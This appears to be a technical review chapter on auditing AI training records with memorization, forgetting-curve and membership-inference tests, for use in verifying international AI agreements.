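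Unlike training, averaging two sets of weights doesn't use data from any particular segment. Each successive average moves the model a little further along the same line, so the change doesn't favour the passages listed under segment 8 over those listed under segment 12.

Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Pythia with 1 billion parameters, by replacing the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th with averages. Again, 1% of the data was enough to show that the diagonal had disappeared.

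A missing diagonal peak doesn't prove bad faith, because developers may average checkpoints openly, as Ai2 did for the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A verifier would have to treat a declared average as a separate operation, which it can check exactly by recomputing the average from the original checkpoints.

### Listed data that the model skipped

A developer might claim more training data than it used, for instance to take credit for safety-related material that the model never processed. A clear diagonal peak does not show that the model trained on *all* of a segment, because training on half of it would still produce a peak.

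Choi and colleagues estimate the largest fraction of data that the developer could have skipped. The data-order test compares a segment with other training data because the model may have trained on the segment at another time. If the developer skipped data, the model never trained on it, so the proper comparison is with the validation set.

The verifier computes the memorization deltas of the validation passages and finds the value that a fraction $p$ of them, say 10%, fall below. It then computes the fraction $B$ of passages in the claimed segment that fall below the same value. Passages that the model trained on should rarely fall below it, since their loss has just dropped. Skipped passages should fall below it as often as validation passages, with frequency $p$.

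Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped, and let $f$ be the share of trained passages that nevertheless fall into the low range. Then

$$B = \kappa p + (1-\kappa) f \;\ge\; \kappa p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa \le \lambda = \frac{B}{p}$$

The inequality holds because the second term cannot be negative. The ratio $\lambda$ is therefore an upper limit on the skipped fraction, and the verifier can compute it without knowing $f$.

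Suppose that 4% of the segment's passages fall into the lowest 10% of validation deltas. Then the developer skipped at most 0.04 / 0.10 = 40% of the segment. In a segment of 1,000 passages, the verifier would have found 40 in this low range. If the developer had skipped half of the segment, about 500 passages would behave like unseen text, and about 50 of those would be in the low range, which is more than the 40 found.

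The true figure may be much lower than 40%. If 1% of trained passages fall into the low range anyway, the skipped fraction is a third. If 4% do, the developer skipped nothing. A high ratio is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, not a finding of fraud, but a low ratio is informative by itself. The limit is useful only if the ratio is close to zero in an honest record, which requires that trained passages hardly ever look like unseen ones.

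The derivation assumes that the developer skipped passages at random, so that the validation set represents them fairly. It also assumes that skipping part of the segment doesn't change the cut-off value for the lowest share of validation deltas. The limit still holds if this second assumption fails, because the trained passages contribute at least zero.

Even so, the estimated ratio can be lower than the true fraction. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in their GPT-2 experiment. It occurs when the share of skipped passages in the low range is below $p$ and too few trained passages fall there to make up the difference. Chance adds to the error when the skipped fraction is small. With 4,800 sampled passages, a skipped fraction of 5% and $p$ at 10%, a verifier would expect only 24 skipped passages in the low range, give or take 5, so the estimate would typically fall between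 0.04 and 0.06.

The GPT-2 experiment tested skipped fractions of 0%, 5%, 50% and 95%, using 1% of the data and 20 random seeds. The ratio consistently separated honest segments from false ones, even when only 5% was missing. At 50%, the deltas formed two humps, one for passages the model had trained on and one for passages it had not. The ratio in effect measures the size of the lower hump. Changing $p$ made little difference, especially for the honest segments.

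In the Pythia models, the ratio gave a tight limit on honest segments for the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the 70-million-parameter model. Deltas of just-trained and unseen text overlap heavily in that smallest model, so many trained passages fall in the low range and push the ratio up. A verifier would learn only that the developer might have skipped a large part of the data, and would end up retraining honest segments.

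Choi and colleagues also varied the spacing of the checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter model. The ratio rose as the segments grew longer. This fits a forgetting curve, because the model has had more time to forget passages from the start of a longer segment. But at 5,000 steps between checkpoints, the ratio was still only about 0.05, with $p$ at either 10% or 20%. With $p$ at 10%, about 0.5% of the trained passages fell into a range that holds 10% of unseen text. A developer could store about 29 checkpoints over a Pythia run instead of 143 and still show that it had skipped no more than about a twentieth of each segment, though the data-order test would become coarser.

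### Unlisted data that the model trained on

The verifier does not have the undeclared passages, so it can only look for their side effects on the declared ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding data to a single GPT-2 training segment (the first, the tenth or the eighteenth), either 50% more text from the same web collection or 5% more data from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Across four random seeds, the memorization test on a 1% sample found no difference from an honest run with either addition.

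Extra data leaves a sign in the weights, because additional updates generally move a model further. The distance between checkpoints spiked across an altered segment. When Choi and colleagues retrained the suspicious segments on the declared data, the resulting weights were further from the reported checkpoint than repeated honest runs were from one another. They repeated the experiment on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, adding about 32 sequences to each batch of 1,024. Retraining still distinguished altered segments from honest ones, and the spike in weight distance was visible for the segment in the middle of training.

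It is less clear how small an addition retraining can detect. The preprint said that it detects "even small amounts of data addition". The conference version, published later that year, claims only that the weight distance reveals a significant amount of added data, or added data of a different kind. The more cautious wording seems right, because the experiments cover two small models and one addition size for each kind of data.

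A spike also stands out only if its neighbours are normal. If a developer added data throughout the run, every distance would be larger and none would look odd. The protocol therefore includes retraining a few randomly chosen segments, which shows how long a segment should be without added data. If a third of all segments contain added data, five random choices include at least one of them about 87% of the time. If a developer replaced some listed data with unlisted data, the segment's length might look normal, but the skipped-data test would apply.

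Choi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks can detect a modest addition confined to a few segments. They conclude that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on some rare input, because either might involve only a tiny part of a segment. The method also cannot detect small direct changes to the weights that involve no training data.

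### The cost of testing 1% of the data

The estimate that the new tests cost 1.3% of the original training comes from a short sum. For every segment, the verifier takes a sample of passages equal to 1% of the segment's size and measures the following losses:

- the sampled passages at the checkpoint before the segment and at the one after it (two measurements per passage)
- an equally large sample of validation passages at the later checkpoint (one measurement, because the verifier already has the earlier value from the previous segment)
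- an equally large sample drawn from all of the training data, at the later checkpoint (one measurement)

That makes four measurements for every sampled passage. A measurement takes about a third of the computation of a training update on the same passage, because it needs only a forward pass through the model and no calculation of corrections. The total is

$$4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.013$$

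The sum is slightly too low if the verifier draws new comparison passages from the training data for every segment. The data-order test uses deltas, which require losses at two checkpoints, so new passages would add a fifth measurement and raise the sum to about 1.7%. Reusing the same passages throughout avoids this. The verifier also has to hash the whole dataset once to check the data order, which takes little computation compared with training.

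The figure leaves out two larger items, the search for a joined record and retraining. The search, which the protocol treats as optional, needs losses at several neighbouring checkpoints. Measuring each segment at ten checkpoints instead of two would triple the total to 4% of the training computation. Retraining one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run takes 5.6%, over four times as much as all the loss tests together, and retraining five of the 143 segments in a Pythia run takes 3.5%. The total computation therefore depends mostly on how many segments look suspicious, and Choi and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

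### Conditions for using the protocol

The verifier has to see the training data, weights and code, which companies guard closely, and Choi and colleagues assume that it keeps them secret. Retraining also requires hardware that can reproduce the developer's segments, at least approximately. If that hardware is too specialised or expensive, they suggest that the developer rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier can apply the same tests to the shorter segments. Nobody had tried this when they proposed it. The loss signal should be at least as strong in shorter segments, because memorization has less time to fade.

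Besides reinforcement learning, the scheme excludes methods that train several models together, because their data is likewise unknown in advance.

For agreements between countries, Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to inspections under the New START treaty on nuclear launchers, in which one side examines what the other has declared. The protocol can check the history of a disclosed model, but it does not help find secret ones.

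### Proposals since 2023

Two long studies of treaty verification took up the idea in 2025. One of them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes a check in which an inspector reruns segments of training and tests various checkpoints for memorization of recent data. It rates the check's feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take one to three years. Ideally, the check would run in a data center that both sides trust and would reveal only its result. The study pairs the check with chips that occasionally save a snapshot, or a hash, of the weights in their memory, so that the evidence would include more than the files the developer chose to keep.

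*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on retraining between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and draws on Choi and colleagues for rules against forged records. It adds that the verifier must examine the training code, since a faithful rerun proves little if the code does something other than ordinary training. It makes the same exception for online reinforcement learning. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible chip-level measures, inspectors would apply this kind of check to logs from a sample of chips.

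In separate work on model ownership, Chang, Jiang and colleagues build a new scheme on trajectory matching, a technique previously used to compress training datasets (*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*). They report that it withstands attacks that broke earlier schemes. Their aim is still to show who trained a model, which does not require accounting for every passage in the training data.

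Liu and Sharma ran the most direct test of the memorization method against a competitor. They altered training data by swapping, adding and removing sequences, and compared how often different methods detected the changes. As in the GPT-2 simulation, the memorization method could not reliably detect additions. Their own method, which replays only 1% of the updates, caught nearly all alterations of the size that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. The chance of detection grows with the number of false updates. Each has about a 1% chance of being replayed, so the chance that none of 300 is replayed is about 5%.

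That protection depends on recording software that runs on the developer's own machines, and the practical version of the method assumes that the developer cannot forge what the software reports. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent try to produce a false certificate, and it failed to do so in eight hours, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. The developer also has to run the software from the start of training, so the method cannot be used on a model that already exists. Loss tests need only the data order and ordinary checkpoints, so they work on existing models such as Pythia.

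## A batch shown once: recall that stops falling

The test for joined runs depends on the tail of the forgetting curve, the small advantage that remains thousands of steps after the last exposure. If the tail keeps shrinking, a verifier can use it to estimate when the model last trained on a text. If it settles at a constant level, the verifier can tell only that the exposure was long ago. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) measured such a curve in a controlled experiment and found that it levels off at a value that depends on the size of the model.

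### One exposure in a long run

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters for many epochs, or full passes, over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with about 103 million tokens. The forgetting experiments started from a checkpoint partway through training, trained the model once on a "special batch" made up of the entire held-out validation set, and then resumed normal training. As training continued, they measured exact recall $R$, the share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted exactly.

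The special batch comes from the same collection as the training text, so the model later trains on more data of the same kind, as it does after seeing a passage in the middle of an ordinary run. In studies of catastrophic forgetting, a model instead loses an old skill while it trains on a different kind of data.

In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, recall of the special batch fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly. It changed by on the order of 0.01 per epoch in the first three epochs, or about one token in 100, and by at most on the order of 0.001 per epoch in the last three. Tirumala and colleagues call the level the curve approaches the "forgetting baseline" and estimate it as the lowest recall measured during the run.

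For several model sizes, the change in recall from one epoch to the next shrank exponentially towards zero, which supports a real floor, at least over the length of these runs. The lowest value in a finite run does not by itself show a floor, because recall could still be falling slowly. If it fell by 0.02 times the natural logarithm of the number of epochs, it would drop by about 0.01 per epoch around epoch 2 and 0.001 per epoch around epoch 20, much like the measured figures, but it would lose a further 0.046 between epochs 20 and 200.

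### Reading a date off the curve

A simple model of the curve shows what a floor does to a timestamp. Suppose that recall falls exponentially towards a baseline $b$:

$$R(t) = b + a\,e^{-t/s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = s \ln\frac{a}{R-b}$$

Here $t$ is the number of epochs since the exposure, $a$ is the curve's height above the baseline right after the exposure, and $s$ sets how fast the curve decays. With the invented values $a = 0.10$ and $s = 10$, recall drops by about 0.01 per epoch at first and by 0.001 per epoch after 23 epochs. Suppose the verifier can measure recall to within 0.002, which takes about 62,000 tokens if the positions are independent.

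| True epochs since exposure | Recall above the baseline | Range the verifier can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0607 | 4.7 to 5.3 |
| 15 | 0.0223 | 14 to 16 |
| 30 | 0.0050 | 27 to 35 |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 35 or more |

After 45 epochs the remaining excess is smaller than the measurement error, so the verifier cannot set an upper limit on the batch's age. A batch from 45 epochs ago looks the same as one from 400 epochs ago. Measuring 100 times as many tokens reduces the error tenfold, but because the excess shrinks tenfold every 23 epochs, this extends the measurable range by only 23 epochs.

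The verifier also has to know the baseline precisely. If the true baseline is 0.01 higher than the verifier assumes, a batch that reached the floor long ago appears to be 23 epochs old.

### What raises the baseline

The baseline rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Tirumala and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less, and note that these models may therefore retain more sensitive information. A verifier would need to correct a small model's baseline before applying it to a large one.

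The baseline also rises with repetition. The researchers trained the 125-million-parameter model on the special batch several times before resuming normal training, and more repetitions gave a higher baseline, with differences on the order of 0.01. That is as large as the error in the example above, so a verifier who assumed a single exposure could mistake an old, repeated text for a more recent one.

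When they instead inserted the batch at intervals, one exposure at a time, the baseline changed by only on the order of 0.001, whatever the interval. Later evidence supports this only in part. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted scientific papers into a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A single copy raised the log-likelihood by 0.023 per token relative to similar papers they left out. Four copies spread over the stage raised it by 0.080, and four copies packed into 1% of the stage raised it by 0.076. Spacing made little difference there either, but the effects of widely spaced copies clearly added up. The two studies used different measures, and only the OLMo run was a single pass over a large dataset.

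### When the batch went in

To test whether the timing of the exposure matters, Tirumala and colleagues inserted the special batch into the 125-million-parameter model's training at epochs 14, 39 and 63. The differences between the resulting baselines were on the order of 0.001 at most. A verifier can therefore use the same baseline for text from different points in the run, but can't use it to tell when the model saw the text.

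The learning rate was nearly the same at all three insertions. The schedule raised it over the first 375 million tokens and then lowered it to zero over the rest of 100 billion tokens, which is about 970 epochs of WikiText-103. If the decline was linear, the rate was still at 99% of its peak at epoch 14 and at 94% at epoch 63. The experiment therefore varied the time of exposure with little change in the size of the updates.

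In ordinary pretraining both change, so it matters when the model sees an example. Lesci and colleagues found that, at the end of their first pass through the data, the Pythia models had most strongly memorized the segments they had seen last. For many earlier segments, the remaining effect was too small to detect. The researchers suggest that large updates early in training leave a stronger initial trace and overwrite more of what came before, while the small updates late in training do less of both.

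Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by experiment in *Hubble*. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the same kinds of text inserted at different phases of pretraining, and found that the models could forget text that did not appear again. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

Recall can end at the same level regardless of when a document was shown, even after a good deal of forgetting. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early were about as detectable at the end as documents inserted late. Banaei and colleagues also scored the checkpoints in between and found that early documents had started from a much higher peak, when the learning rate was high, and then faded for longer. These two effects nearly cancelled out. This cannot explain the equal baselines in the WikiText runs, where the learning rate hardly changed,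 but it is a reason for a verifier to examine several checkpoints and not only the last.

### How much of the floor is memory

The forgetting baseline is the raw share of tokens the model predicts correctly, including those it could have predicted without memorizing them. Ordinary text contains many such tokens. In the Pythia experiment of Eichin and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model ranked the right token first at more than 40% of the positions in the control sequences. Without a comparison model that never trained on the special batch, we can't rule out that a baseline of 0.45 consists of 0.44 from ordinary prediction skill and 0.01 from memory.

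Two of the findings would be expected if skill made up most of the floor. Larger models generally predict unseen text better, so the floor would rise with model size even if no model retained anything from the batch. Skill also doesn't depend on when the batch was inserted, so insertions at epochs 14, 39 and 63 would end at the same level.

The effect of repetition is better evidence of lasting memory. Those runs used the same model size, training text and special batch, and differed only in how often the model trained on that batch, so ordinary skill can't explain a difference of order 0.01 between them. The lasting effect of one exposure may well be similar in size, which would make it a small part of the baseline.

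Lesci and colleagues raise the same objection to extractability as a measure. If we count a passage as memorized whenever the model can complete it, we assume that the model would have failed without training on it. They consider this assumption reasonable for long and complex passages but not for short or simple ones. The assumption is much less reasonable for single tokens, many of which are function words or the second halves of familiar names. Even the smallest Pythia model, in which they found no lasting effect, would have a baseline well above zero if measured by exact recall alone.

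### Recall flattens while perplexity rises

Perplexity is the exponential of the per-example loss, $e^{\ell}$, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the perplexity of the special batch kept rising after exact recall had flattened. Tirumala and colleagues report very similar trends in their other forgetting experiments.

Recall and perplexity can diverge because a token can lose probability and still rank first, and because perplexity also changes at positions where the model was already wrong. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, and only the first two are its top choices, recall is 0.5 and perplexity is about 6.8. Some epochs later, the probabilities might fall to 0.5, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.005. If the first two tokens are still the top choices, recall is still 0.5, but perplexity has risen to about 12.3.

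Tirumala and colleagues interpret the rising perplexity as a loss of confidence in the exact predictions. They stress that the loss alone would not have revealed the baseline where recall stops falling, and concede that exact recall ignores confidence. Once recall is flat, it gives a verifier no further information about elapsed time, but a loss that is still changing might.

Some of that change probably has nothing to do with forgetting. When a model trains repeatedly on a small corpus, its perplexity on unseen text eventually rises, which is how Tirumala and colleagues define the start of overfitting. The same drift affects the special batch after its single exposure, so a verifier who uses loss as a timestamp has to subtract the drift on unseen text, as the memorization score does.

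Loss corrected in this way can also flatten, as it did in Lesci and colleagues' Pythia estimates. But small differences can remain after the curve appears flat. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the data order of an OLMo model's first pass trillions of tokens later, although they needed a very large sample.

### Many passes over a small corpus

Training on WikiText-103 differs from pretraining on web data in ways that may affect where the curve flattens. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has about 26 parameters per token of its training data, while the largest Pythia model has one parameter for every 17 tokens of the deduplicated Pile. With enough epochs, the WikiText models predicted 90% of their training tokens exactly. By then they had little left to learn from further passes, which may be one reason they stopped forgetting the special batch.

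The competing text is also limited, because one epoch after the insertion the model has already trained on everything that could overwrite the batch, and later epochs only repeat it. In a single pass over web data, every batch brings new text, so there is less reason to expect recall to settle early. Tirumala and colleagues used a larger corpus of 39 billion tokens to measure how quickly models memorize, but limited computing power restricted their forgetting experiments to WikiText-103.

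The time scales also differ greatly. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, a batch holds about a million tokens, so an epoch of WikiText-103 takes about 100 updates. The three epochs of fastest forgetting would fit into less than a third of the interval between two regular Pythia checkpoints, and no saved weights would record them. The plateau in Pythia came after about 52 billion tokens of further training, roughly 500 times the length of WikiText-103. To learn how far back a forgetting curve can date text, a verifier would therefore have to measure the curve on a model trained in much the same way as the one under audit.

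## Canaries and membership tests in speech, image and language models

Tirumala and colleagues had no comparison model that never trained on the special batch. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues included one in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). They came from privacy research and asked how long after a model trains on an example an attacker can still detect that it did. They tested an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a language model with 110 million parameters.

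### Forgetting as the failure of an attack

"Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples" defines forgetting relative to an attack, a success rate and a number of steps. A training algorithm has forgotten an example after $k$ steps if, $k$ steps after it last used the example, the attack succeeds no more often than the chosen rate. For example, if the attack is a membership test, half of the candidates are members and the chosen rate is 50%, the algorithm has forgotten the example once the attacker does no better than random guessing.

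Under this definition, an example can count as forgotten under one attack but not another. Jagielski and colleagues used the best attacks they knew, but concede that this cannot prove forgetting happened. An example that the model never memorized also counts as forgotten, with $k = 0$. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a failed attack that the model saw the example long ago.

To measure forgetting, they train two models on the same data, except that one model's data also includes a small set of extra examples. They choose examples that a model can only get right by memorizing them, because they want to know how long memorization lasts in the worst cases. Both models then continue training on the ordinary data alone, and at intervals the attacker tries to tell which of the two was trained on the extra examples.

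The procedure has two versions. One mixes the extra examples into the data for many steps and then removes them, as happens when a company pretrains a model on sensitive text and later fine-tunes it on something else. The other inserts them at a single chosen step and suits models that go through their data only a few times.

### Exposure

For the speech and language models, the extra examples were canaries, artificial sequences that the researchers drew at random from a large set of possible ones. Exposure measures how much easier training has made it to guess which canary they inserted:

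$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |S| - \log_2 \operatorname{rank}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible canaries, and $\operatorname{rank}(s)$ is the position of the inserted canary $s$ when an attacker sorts the whole set by loss, lowest first. With 1,024 possible canaries, the inserted one has an exposure of 10 if it has the lowest loss, 5 if it ranks 32nd, and 1 if it ranks in the middle, so an exposure of about 1 is what chance would give. Before ranking, the researchers subtract from each sequence's loss the average loss it gets from models trained without the canaries, so that easily predicted sequences gain no advantage.

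Jagielski and colleagues trained the speech model for 100,000 steps on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. The canaries were strings of seven or ten random words, read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The researchers removed them from the data after 50,000 steps. For canaries that had appeared 20 times in the dataset, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, which means a typical canary's rank fell from the top 1 in 16,000 to the top 1 in 50. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries that the model had never trained on.

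The language model trained for one pass, about 83,000 steps, over C4, a large collection of web text. The canaries were sequences of random tokens, inserted in a single batch with up to 100 copies of each. Exposure reached only about 2 and returned to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps. A model can't predict random tokens better than chance unless it has memorized them, so this curve has a known baseline, unlike the recall curves of Tirumala and colleagues. But a canary that goes from the top quarter of the list to the middle was never well memorized, so the result is little evidence of how a model forgets text it has learned thoroughly.

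The attack on the image model, a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, was a membership test. After 50 of 90 epochs, the researchers trained the model on one batch of extra images ten times. They then measured precision, the share of images the attacker claimed as members that really were members, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Precision was very high at first and fell over ten epochs, or 50,000 steps, to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. By then the attacker was finding about 19% of the true members while wrongly claiming 10% of the non-members.

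Like the memorization delta, this attack subtracts each image's score at the checkpoint just before the insertion.

Accuracy on the inserted images had stopped falling 20,000 steps after the insertion, but the membership test still had a precision of about 70% at that point. So accuracy can level off while the model retains a trace of the images, as with exact recall in the language models of the previous section. Loss took longer to level off and gave a forgetting speed closer to that of the membership test.

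### Repetition, difficulty and learning rate

Repetition had the clearest effect. Precision for images inserted ten times took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70%. For images inserted once, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. Part of this difference comes from measuring forgetting as the time taken to reach a fixed level, since a trace that starts higher takes longer to reach that level even if it fades at the same rate.

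In the OLMo 2 experiment of Banaei and colleagues, the average gain in log-likelihood grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 per token at 32 copies. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a test could identify 6% of the papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each group of repeated papers had only about 100, so these percentages are rough.

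Jagielski and colleagues also found that models forgot hard examples more slowly than easy ones, which they forgot almost at once. Hard examples here are test images on which a fully trained model has a high loss. The results for repeated images used hard examples, so the ten-epoch curve describes something close to a worst case. A verifier who samples a training segment at random gets mostly ordinary passages, and the signal in each will probably fade sooner.

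The learning rate affected forgetting mainly when it changed during training. Raising or lowering it for the whole run made little difference, because this scales an example's own update and later updates equally. The ImageNet schedule cut the rate to a tenth at epoch 60. Images inserted just before the cut were still easy to detect 14,000 steps later, because their own updates were ten times as large as those that followed. Images inserted just after it were forgotten unusually fast, and forgetting returned to its normal speed about two epochs later. The researchers suspect that the model is unstable for a while after such a cut.

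A verifier who calibrates a forgetting curve on one part of a run could therefore misjudge the age of text seen shortly before or after a cut. The effect of insertion time was otherwise inconsistent. ImageNet classifiers forgot images inserted at epoch 20 sooner than those inserted later, but there was little difference between images inserted at epoch 40 and at epoch 80. In the language model, it made little difference whether the canaries were inserted after 10% or 50% of the run. Model size had little effect on forgetting on ImageNet, except that the largest classifier forgot hard images more slowly.

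### Why examples fade

Models are not guaranteed to forget. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case in which a simple clustering method never forgets an early outlier. The data form three clusters but the method may use only two, so it has to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. The outlier determines which one, and hundreds of later data points don't reverse the choice. In 200 trials, a tester could nearly always tell whether the outlier had been in the training data.

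They trace the fading in ordinary training to randomness that the attacker doesn't know, and prove it for a very simple model. The model is an estimate $\theta$ of the average of some data. At each step it moves towards one example $x$, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 2\eta(\theta - x)$$

Two runs start from the same estimate. The first trains on an example $v$, the second on its opposite $-v$, and both then train on $k$ fresh examples drawn at random from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The theorem limits how well anyone can tell the two runs apart from their final estimates. It uses the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

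$$D_\alpha \le \frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

For a single number with mean zero, the last factor is the square of $v$'s distance from the mean in standard deviations. If $v$ is three standard deviations from the mean and $\alpha = 2$, the bound is $36/k$, which is 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.036 after 1,000. Both distributions are normal with the same spread, so the divergence also determines how often the best possible test can correctly tell the two runs apart.

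| Steps since the example | Highest possible success, any learning rate | Success at a learning rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 100 | 62% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 50% |

The bound matches the experiments: unusual examples, which have a large last factor, take longer to fade. The paper states in an aside that forgetting never happens when this factor is zero, but this appears to be a slip, because the bound is then zero too and the two runs are identical from the start. The $1/k$ decay is an upper bound and does not describe a typical forgetting curve. The proof gives the exact divergence, which approaches the bound only for very small learning rates. At any fixed learning rate, the divergence eventually shrinks exponentially, which is why the last column falls so much faster. The theorem assumes normally distributed data and a model far simpler than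 a neural network, so it explains why fading can happen but can't be used to date examples in a real training run.

### A tester who knows the data order

In the same example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and data with a standard deviation of 1, the two runs end on average 0.016 apart after 100 steps. The random examples in between scatter each final estimate by about 0.10, which hides the gap from an attacker who doesn't know those examples and their order. A tester who does can calculate where each run will end, which removes the scatter.

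Jagielski and colleagues prove that in this deterministic case the two runs never reach the same estimate, because each step multiplies the gap by $1 - 2\eta$, which shrinks it but never to zero. This holds in exact arithmetic, but after 1,000 steps the gap in the example would be about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and ordinary 32-bit numbers would round it away.

They then tried this attack on a classifier trained on FMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The attacker knew the complete training set and the batch order, and replayed training with and without the example being tested. According to the text, the attacker identified examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy even after 95 epochs, and the missing 3% probably came from unavoidable randomness in the graphics processors. According to the figure caption, accuracy was always perfect, even after 45 epochs of updates. The text and caption also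 differ on whether the model was a logistic regression or a neural network. In both accounts, an attacker without this knowledge became steadily worse at identifying examples.

Whether a model has forgotten a passage therefore depends on what the tester knows. A privacy attacker usually has the finished model and perhaps some similar text. A verifier with a training record has the claimed order of all the data and the committed checkpoints on either side of each segment. The verifier could train twice from the earlier checkpoint, once with a disputed passage and once without, and see which result is closer to the later checkpoint. This applies segment retraining to one passage and requires computing two segments. The passage is never more than one segment old, so fading matters much less than it does for the attacker.

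Hardware noise is the main obstacle. The clothing classifier was tiny, but in a model with billions of weights, that noise could hide the effect of one passage among a million.

Loss tests use much less of this knowledge, but knowing the order still helps. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small models for up to ten passes over a collection of children's stories, reshuffling the data each time. Using the order of each pass, which the test requires, they found that the final models' likelihoods still correlated with the order of many, but not all, of the earlier passes.

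Banaei and colleagues measured how much a tester gains from different reference models. For each pair of similar documents, they had flipped a coin to decide which one to insert late in OLMo 2's training. They scored tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers documents that the model trained on once. Its last column gives the number of document pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that the model trained on a collection.

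| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of several tests) | 0.566 | not given |
| The public checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| A twin trained on the same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Knowing the exact order added little to knowing the data. But this twin differs from the model by thousands of inserted documents, whereas the attacker in the clothing experiment replayed training with only one example changed. The other insertions also shifted the model's predictions on documents it never trained on, and these uneven shifts account for most of the scatter between documents. Training on many arXiv papers raised the log-likelihood of held-out arXiv papers by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that training on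 a particular paper added.

The memorization delta uses an earlier checkpoint as its reference, as in the second row of the table. A verifier with checkpoints every 1,000 steps has a much closer reference than the public checkpoint, which is nearly 24,000 updates older than the final model. But the shift on unseen papers suggests that the delta can mislead when a segment has a higher proportion of one kind of text than the validation set.

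Even the twin with the same order gave poor evidence about a single document. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the members. A score that allows for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%, mostly by identifying more of the long arXiv papers.

### Recency in larger language models

Early tests on language models suggested that there was little to detect. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6. They attributed this to the very large datasets, the single pass through them, and the heavy overlap in wording between members and non-members. They also found that attacks did noticeably better on recently seen members. To keep this from distorting a comparison between checkpoints,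 they drew the members for each checkpoint from its latest 100 training steps.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. Attacks on it stayed near chance throughout training, and Duan and colleagues could not explain why. Kuditipudi and colleagues later found that this model had apparently trained on the standard Pile, not the deduplicated one. This could explain the result, because the passages listed for its latest 100 steps would then not have been recent.

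The attacks in that study needed at most one reference model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the suspect model with many others trained on different random halves of the data. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack and a single training pass through the data, AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

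In a 140-million-parameter model, examples from late in training were more likely to be correctly identified as members than examples from early in training. This trend holds on average, but individual cases were very noisy. Within a single batch, the chance of a correct identification varied by more than 15 percentage points between examples, and for many it was close to 50%. Changing the random seed could also flip the result for a given example. Longer examples were often easier to identify, so a verifier comparing segments needs them to contain passages of similar length, which random shuffling normally ensures.

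A test on the final model alone can completely miss how recently the model saw a document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 updates peaked at a gain of 0.084 per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018 per token.

Across all insertion times, the effect was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true decline is larger, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after the insertion and missed the actual peak. The match between early and late documents also depends on the schedule in that stage, where the learning rate fell steadily to zero. In Wei and colleagues' runs, early text did end up less well memorized.

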